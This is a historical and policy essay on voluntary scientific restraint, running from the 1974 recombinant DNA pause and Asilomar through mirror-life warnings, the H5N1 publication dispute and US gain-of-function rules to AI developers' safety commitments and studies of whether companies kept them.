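Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread tumour genes to people. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant but gave up putting the viral DNA into bacteria.

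Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), simplified the technique, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Other scientists began asking for the materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up two years earlier. When Berg asked callers about the hazards, he found they hadn't thought about them.

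In June 1973, most of the participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the academy that some of the new hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested that it set up a committee to study the problem and, if necessary, recommend guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates the call for a pause to this conference, but Singer and Soll did not ask for one in their letter.

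The academy turned to Berg, whose committee went further. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria but did not ask them to stop.

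It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

Berg's appeal had the prominent backing that Szilard's 1939 plan had lacked. The academy's research council endorsed it, and the signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

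### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Watson wanted to lift it with or without guidelines. Others disagreed about which experiments were dangerous, and nobody could measure the risks. On the last night, lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident, which, Berg recalled, "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up to write a statement, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

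The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), says that most of the work should proceed, with precautions that match the estimated risk. It describes four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers follow the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as not eating at the bench. At the highest, they work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. The statement relies even more on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It asks scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. It also calls for regular reviews, because the risks might turn out to be smaller than people feared.

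The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months. The scientists who had called for it then replaced it with a set of conditions for the research and a much shorter list of experiments to defer.

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) says they treated deliberate misuse as outside the meeting's scope. Some participants discussed biological warfare, according to Distillations, but the final statement deals only with accidents. Containment measures such as airlocks and weakened bacteria cannot stop a government that wants to make a dangerous organism. Leaving weapons out probably made agreement easier, since biologists could set containment rules themselves but had no control over what armies would do.

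### The guidelines of 1976

On the day the meeting ended, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months, partly because the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing that many scientists resented.

Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". Several communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. He issued the guidelines on 23 June without waiting for the environmental study that federal law appeared to require. He was defending that decision, so he had a reason to make the situation sound urgent. If he was right, the agreements were weakening little more than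 a year after scientists made them, even though by then they allowed most work to go ahead.

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that an agency should not regulate the research it pays for.

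Fredrickson later admitted that the NIH had forgotten to include a procedure for changing the rules. The rules barely changed for two and a half years, while evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe. A revision in January 1979 exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others, and a year later the NIH moved nearly all of them to the lowest level of precautions. Distillations says that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but the National Library of Medicine describes them as still in force after three decades.

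### How well scientists complied

Cook-Deegan's paper for the national bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation of the voluntary pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists observed it universally, but this cannot be confirmed because nobody inspected the laboratories. However, a scientist who broke the pause could claim credit only by publishing, and a paper published too soon would have exposed the breach.

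The known breaches all came later, under the NIH's guidelines. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, both at UCSF, cloned rat genes using carrier DNA that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH's director had not yet certified. Ullrich, who was new to the country, apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. He learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the carrier was uncertified, but he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after confirming that he had the insulin gene. He then repeated the work with a certified carrier that was less safe than the first.

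His laboratory's directors announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* revealed in September. In a later patent case, a federal judge found facts that investigations by the university and the NIH had missed. The breach endangered nobody, but it happened during a race to clone the first mammalian gene, when the incentive to break the rules was unusually strong.

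Cook-Deegan counts one other violation, a deliberate one. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, mainly because he had broken the rules that protect patients. The count of two violations is probably too low, since the Associated Press' *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reports that Samuel Ian Kennedy, a researcher in San Diego, admitted accidentally cloning the wrong virus, in violation of the guidelines.

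The NIH could restrict recombinant DNA research by withholding funds, as it did in a false alarm at Harvard. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) reports that the agency stopped Charles Thomas, who called the dangers of the research imaginary, from spending his funds on it because he had no agreement on file. Investigators found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines all along. He waited about five months for permission to use the money again.

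### Why the pause worked

Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments in 1975. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that the work could be kept more or less under control because only "a very tiny number of people" were doing it. Most of the laboratories also depended on NIH funding, which mattered more after February 1975 because the NIH had no rules to enforce before then.

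The pause was short and had a defined end. Watson had suggested that the letter announce a meeting, to limit the delay. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to a few laps under the caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down but keep their positions. A laboratory that waited lost some time but did not expect to lose its place to a rival. More scientists would probably have refused if the signers had asked for an indefinite halt or a halt to all recombinant DNA work.

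Fear of legislation strengthened compliance once the guidelines were in place. In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violating the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Congress considered at least twelve bills and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. Cook-Deegan thinks researchers followed the guidelines at first because they feared an accident, and soon also because they realized a breach could turn the public against them. Privately funded scientists followed the guidelines too.

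Distillations says that nobody has repeated such a show of unity since, although influenza researchers did pause some of their experiments in 2012.

### Success, needless alarm or a way to keep the public out

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, described three competing memories of the original meeting: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, or as an attempt by an elite to avoid regulation.

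David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter and set aside some of his polio research, defended the first view. "Things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did," he said. The National Library of Medicine adds that three decades of research produced no new epidemic by accident. That record cannot show that the precautions prevented one, since the experiments may have been harmless anyway. Baltimore's case is stronger if success means that rivals kept an agreement to their own disadvantage and relaxed the rules as they learned more.

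Watson regretted signing even before the meeting. In 1977 he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". Later results support him on the risk. By February 1978 Berg himself had written in a draft letter that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm. Fredrickson also concedes that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic, so some of the alarm was avoidable even then. But Watson was judging the decision partly by evidence that nobody had in 1974, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice. The rules that the NIH could not easily revise hindered science more than the pause did.

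J. Benjamin Hurlbut made the third criticism in *Science* in 2025. In the opening of his article, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, he argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He writes that this may win them public acquiescence and freedom in the short run, but in the end it has produced distrust. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at the original meeting, had made a similar point when he told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society.

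Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, support much of this criticism. In 1976 the city council halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended rules much like the NIH's, which the city made law. Ordinary people could evidently understand the question, and giving them a say did not end the research. At the NIH, Fredrickson had reservations about adding lay members to the advisory committee but later decided that they had reduced the political tension.

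Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to test. Secrecy cannot explain all of the hostility of 1976 and 1977, because the scientists had published their warning and invited sixteen journalists to Asilomar. But they decided on their own which questions to discuss, and left out the ones about weapons and altering people's genes.

### The entreaties of 2025

The anniversary meeting tried to correct some of these faults. Its participants came from 25 countries and included artists, social scientists and people from indigenous organisations as well as biologists. Biological weapons were on the agenda this time. The participants published 27 statements, which they called entreaties. Each statement needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants.

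Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this made the result weaker. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty asks others to act, so it gives a regulator no promise to enforce. Imperiale finds it hard to imagine a repeat of the first meeting, because the tools are now cheap and widely available.

The criticism applies less to the appeal on mirror life, because some of the scientists behind that appeal had already given up their own plans.

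### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers warned that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Their technical report concluded that nobody should develop mirror bacteria.

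Some of the signers had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a group of scientists several million dollars to design and build them, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that recipients of that grant joined the warning. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had both hoped to help create mirror life, now argue against it. The geneticist George Church and the genome researcher Craig Venter also signed.

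Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed the 2025 entreaty not to create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Supporters want to stop work aimed at creating a living mirror organism, but not all work on mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly.

People disagree mostly about research that falls between making mirror molecules and creating a mirror organism. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that some people in medicine and biotechnology fear that restrictions will stifle useful inventions. Some components would make mirror molecules easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one such component, but could accept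 it if researchers never put it into a cell.

The evidence for the danger is also incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria could evade the immune system. Fady's organisation has proposed low-risk experiments to find out. The results could strengthen the case for a ban or show that the fear is exaggerated, as later research did for *E. coli*. Biologists in 1974 had to wait for comparable evidence, because much of it came from the recombinant DNA experiments themselves.

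So far the restraint consists mostly of individual decisions and funding policies. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. The British research funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had declared one, which disappointed Fady. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, says many of the people she consults think it is too early to act. She wants them to say what signs would show that it was time to act.

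By the first section's standard, the outcome is "never tested". The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars to make a mirror microbe. Scientists who hold back now lose no imminent discovery and know of no rival who is trying to make such a microbe. Matthijs Maas found that restraint is easiest under these conditions. They also make it hard to predict whether the restraint will last.

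Berg and his colleagues needed their agreement to last seven months, but an agreement on mirror life would have to last for decades while the number of people able to break it grew. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it.

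Some signers of the appeal wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need to turn its warning into lasting policy. One proposal is to ban mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty still has no inspectors. Researchers planned to discuss the question again at a meeting in Singapore in autumn 2026.

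## Review boards and dangerous virus experiments

In 1974, biologists postponed recombinant DNA experiments that nobody had yet done. In the autumn of 2011, the US government consulted an advisory panel after scientists had already completed two experiments that made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. The only remaining decision was how much of the work journals should print. The panel advised withholding the details, then reversed itself a little over three months later.

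The virus, H5N1, mainly infects birds. By early 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, more than half of them fatal. The virus hardly ever passed from person to person. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch and spread flu much as people do, though a virus that spreads among ferrets will not necessarily spread among people.

### A board that could only advise

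Two events in 2001 made American officials worry about the misuse of biology. Someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people, and Australian researchers published an experiment that had unexpectedly made a mouse virus much deadlier. A National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink then listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special review and proposed a permanent board. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004.

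NSABB (2012) described itself as an independent committee that advises the health secretary, the director of the NIH and every federal body with an interest in the life sciences. It could not give orders to journals, and the government had little more power unless it classified the work. A 1985 presidential directive made classification the means of restricting federally funded basic research and said that the rest should stay open as far as possible. Officials could therefore classify the work or allow full publication, but they had no established way to do anything in between.

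The board's first important case came in 2005. Researchers had reconstructed the flu virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and *Science* was about to publish the work. Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, asked the board for a last-minute review. It voted unanimously for publication and asked the researchers to add a passage on their safety precautions and the work's value to public health. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, said afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it, unless the government had classified it. The vote restrained nobody and did not show whether a journal would accept unwelcome advice.

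### The advice to withhold details

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his H5N1 paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The NIH had funded both projects.

In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), NSABB said the central result was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, and health officials needed to know that it could. But the papers would also have let other people make such a virus. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that someone could misuse.

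The government announced this advice on 20 December 2011 and asked the authors and journals to follow it. They agreed reluctantly. Bruce Alberts, who by then edited *Science*, said his decision would depend heavily on a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

Even if redaction had succeeded, a hostile laboratory would have known that such a virus was possible. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and the board wanted the main finding published.

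### The reversal of March 2012

The WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including both authors and Paul Keim, the board's acting chair. Most were flu researchers or health officials. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

Part of the reason was diplomatic. Fouchier had worked with a virus from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing samples with the WHO in 2007 because it feared companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Governments had agreed only in 2011 on terms for sharing samples and the benefits from them. Withholding results from the countries that supplied the viruses could have endangered that agreement.

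Both authors revised their papers after presenting unpublished data in Geneva. The American board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

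The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and it warned against adding information that would help someone make such a virus. But the six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term. Fouchier had said in late February that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died, contrary to the impression many people had from earlier reports.

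They also disagreed about the benefits. New data from the field had persuaded the majority that knowing which genetic changes mattered could help officials recognise dangerous strains and choose vaccines, though it admitted that more research would have to confirm this. The dissenters replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so officials who looked for the changes seen in the laboratory might overlook more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

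The board's December advice was unanimous partly because it offered a compromise, partial publication. By March the board still wanted a secure way to share the sensitive details, but none existed, so members had to choose between publishing the methods and suppressing them, and they disagreed.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who voted with the minority, wrote to the NIH in April to complain that officials had designed the meeting's agenda and chosen its speakers to produce the outcome they got. He thought the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits, largely from people with an interest in such research. His letter soon leaked.

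The board's report offers a partial answer, since it lists journal editors, security experts and officials who oversaw H5N1 research among those it consulted, but it doesn't record what any of them argued. Osterholm's complaint doesn't fully explain the result either, because the dissenters had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. Still, panels of this kind often face the difficulty he described, because few people understand an unpublished experiment as well as those who did it, and a panel reviewing one has to rely on them.

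On 19 April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. By the first section's standard, the restraint on publication held for a time, about four months for Kawaoka's paper and six for Fouchier's.

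### Why redaction failed

The board's plan required someone to decide who was entitled to the withheld details, check their credentials and send them the details securely. Public health laboratories in every country with H5N1 had a plausible claim, and each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. American physicists circulated withheld papers among themselves in 1940, but the recipients were few and in one country, and the threat of war gave them a reason to keep quiet.

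Export law was another obstacle. American export rules exempt information that anyone can obtain, such as a published paper. Details that a journal held back would not have been exempt, so an American scientist might have needed a licence to send them to a laboratory in Indonesia or Vietnam. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence even to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgement aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

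Redaction also came too late to keep the details within a small group. Co-authors, reviewers, journal staff and board members had all seen the manuscripts before anyone proposed removing the details. In its March report, the board concluded that officials should identify such research early rather than when a manuscript is ready to print. The US government had just released a policy that required federal agencies to do so, the first of several attempts.

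### The researchers' case

Kawaoka argued in *Nature* in January 2012 that H5N1 viruses already circulating in birds might acquire the ability to spread among people, so it was urgent to learn what to look for. He wrote that redaction would slow down scientists who wanted to use the results for surveillance, vaccines and drugs, but would not stop a capable laboratory, because enough information was already public to work out the rest.

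This is a strong argument against redaction but a weaker justification for the experiments. If other scientists could have worked out the missing details from earlier papers, Fouchier and Kawaoka had added less practical knowledge than they claimed. Defenders of the research also pointed out that a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread among people. That possibility makes the virus less frightening, but also less informative about the next pandemic.

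An accident could also release a virus even if nobody had published how to make it. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated in 2014 that ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would have nearly a 20 per cent chance of at least one infection among their staff. They started from a record of about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American laboratories with comparable precautions, which gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or 18 per cent, over 100 laboratory-years. An infected worker would not necessarily infect anyone else. Fouchier objected that the estimate greatly exaggerated the risk at his own laboratory, which had stricter safeguards than average. He may have been right about his laboratory in Rotterdam, but a policy has to cover every laboratory that might take up the work.

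### Two pauses

On 20 January 2012, a month after the board's advice became public, 39 flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka announced a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the work and to let governments discuss it. They extended the pause after the Geneva meeting and ended it on 23 January 2013, saying it had served its purpose. They asked colleagues working in the United States or with US funding to wait until the US government had set its funding conditions, which it did that February.

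No violation of this pause is publicly known. Its signers later lifted it themselves, as had happened in 1975. Few laboratories had the equipment for the work, and the leading ones had already obtained their most important result, so they gave up little by waiting. The pause covered only experiments, and its signers kept arguing for full publication while it lasted.

| Restraint | Who imposed it | Began | Ended | Length |
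|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in H5N1 transmission experiments | The researchers | January 2012 | January 2013 | 12 months |
| Pause in funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS | The White House | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months |
| Suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | The president | May 2025 | In force in late November 2026 | More than 18 months |

The government imposed the next pause after a series of laboratory accidents. In the summer of 2014 officials disclosed that dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have inhaled live anthrax. Government scientists then found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and officials admitted that a laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

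During this crisis, the government dismissed 11 of the advisory board's 23 members. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters that the members learned by email on a Sunday night, and two of them said they had no warning. The NIH ran the board and also funded much of the research it advised on. The board had no control over its own membership, though the dismissals do not prove that anyone wanted to punish the members for their advice.

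On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but the NIH later allowed 10 to resume, five on flu and five on MERS.

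Meanwhile the government commissioned a risk assessment and asked the board, with its new members, for recommendations. In 2016 the board advised that most gain-of-function research did not need extra oversight, but that a small fraction needed much closer review before anyone funded it.

### A review that saw few projects

The NIH lifted the funding pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review process. Funding agencies such as the NIH then referred a proposal to a department committee if they expected the work to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to be highly transmissible, highly virulent and hard to control.

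By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. Two came from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the department approved both in 2018 without announcing it. The public found out when *Science* reported the approvals in February 2019.

Such a low number might mean that scientists seldom proposed these experiments, or that the NIH referred too few of them, since the committee could examine only the projects it received. The definition gave the NIH wide discretion, because applying it meant predicting how a virus would behave before anyone had made it. Surveillance and vaccine development were also largely exempt. In January 2023 the advisory board recommended broadening the definition and removing the general exemptions for both.

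In May 2024, the White House issued a new policy that combined oversight of "dual use research of concern" with oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens. According to the NIH, the policy also extended oversight of dual use research to a much longer list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Institutions had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump directed officials by executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days.

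### From review to prohibition

Trump's order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced the agency's first measures two days after the order, and another *Implementation Update* (2025) on 18 June covered terminating or suspending projects. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline.

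NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against risky virology, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson says the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He thinks it also forbids reconstructing the 1918 virus, work that the advisory board approved for publication in 2005. Both readings fit the policy's list of forbidden outcomes. Wain-Hobson notes that most items on that list appeared in the Fink committee's report more than twenty years earlier.

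The new rules are meant to correct the weakness of the 2017 system. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work could meet the definition, and their institution must certify the answer. The independent review body can audit up to a quarter of the applications in which scientists said their work could not meet it. The body must also publish a yearly report of its recommendations. A scientist whose experiment turns out to be dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This requirement would have applied to something like the mousepox result of 2001. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

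It is still hard to decide what the ban covers. The US government has replaced the earlier lists of microbes with a judgement about likely outcomes, and it defines a potential outcome as one experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy says that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to its definition of dangerous research says that the benefit to medicines and vaccines should be weighed against the harm. A virologist who alters a flu virus to test a vaccine could reasonably conclude from these passages that the experiment is banned or that it is allowed.

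Some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the new policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy could halt research needed to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone from misusing a published method.

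Officials were supposed to issue guidance clearing up some of this uncertainty, but the policy gives the deadline as 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which passed in mid-November, and says that projects already flagged must remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no such guidance and told institutions to keep watching for it. The 2025 suspension therefore remained in force for those projects, alongside a prohibition whose limits the NIH had not yet explained.

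Institutions that receive federal money must report any dangerous research they pay for with other funds, but the government concedes that stopping all such research would require new legislation. A private company or a foreign laboratory without American support can still do the experiments, and the two papers from 2012 are still in print.

The government is also trying to restrict the materials someone would need to use such papers. Under NIH guidance issued on 13 November 2026, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. Rules for the machines that make DNA and RNA in the laboratory follow in October 2027. The advisory board had looked for a way to keep the details from dangerous people, whereas screening is meant to make it harder for people who may already have the details to obtain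 the DNA.

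## AI developers' written commitments, and how they were kept

The American policy on virus research is meant to define in advance which results are too dangerous to seek. Since 2023, several AI developers have written similar definitions for their own models and promised to add safeguards, or stop, when a model meets one. A virologist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding, while an AI company that breaks its promise mostly risks its reputation. The company also usually decides for itself whether a model has met the definition.

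### How a threshold commitment works

The developer describes a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require, then tests each new model for that capability. It promises not to go ahead until those safeguards are in place if the model has the capability or if testing cannot rule it out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability, and released it with a set of protections called ASL-3. These include measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and filters that block dangerous requests.

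The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to consider stopping. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the filters.

The threshold for automating AI research is much harder to test. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the rate of progress. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one and make training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. It acknowledged that the threshold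 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of model capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also reduce the risks of developing it, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The Safety Advisory Group has about as much formal power as the General Advisory Committee had in 1949, although the group's members work for the company they advise.

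Both companies also allowed themselves to change their commitments in response to rivals. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

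### Promises made together

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. According to the White House document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to have people inside and outside the company test their models, protect unreleased weights and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. None of the promises required a company to stop developing a model.

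In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks for managing these risks before a summit in Paris the following February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in 2026, including Anthropic. At least four of the original signers had therefore not produced one by then.

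On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) takes this list from the Canadian government. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong.

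BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had joined a separate White House accord in September. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither country is on the Canadian list. Japan's leader said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

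A promise to switch off a system that has gone wrong is weaker than the Seoul promise not to build one whose risks are too high. The companies that signed both have not withdrawn the Seoul promise. But governments and companies that wanted a new agreement in 2026 settled on testing, reporting and emergency shutdown, which are a smaller sacrifice for a developer than abandoning a model.

### Whether companies did what they promised

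The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the eight White House promises into a rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

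A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights well and disclosed nothing about it. Some of that silence is sensible, because security details could help a thief. The scores are better evidence of how open companies were than of how they acted. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. They reflect the quality of each framework rather than the company's compliance with it, so a company could score badly even if it kept every promise in its framework.

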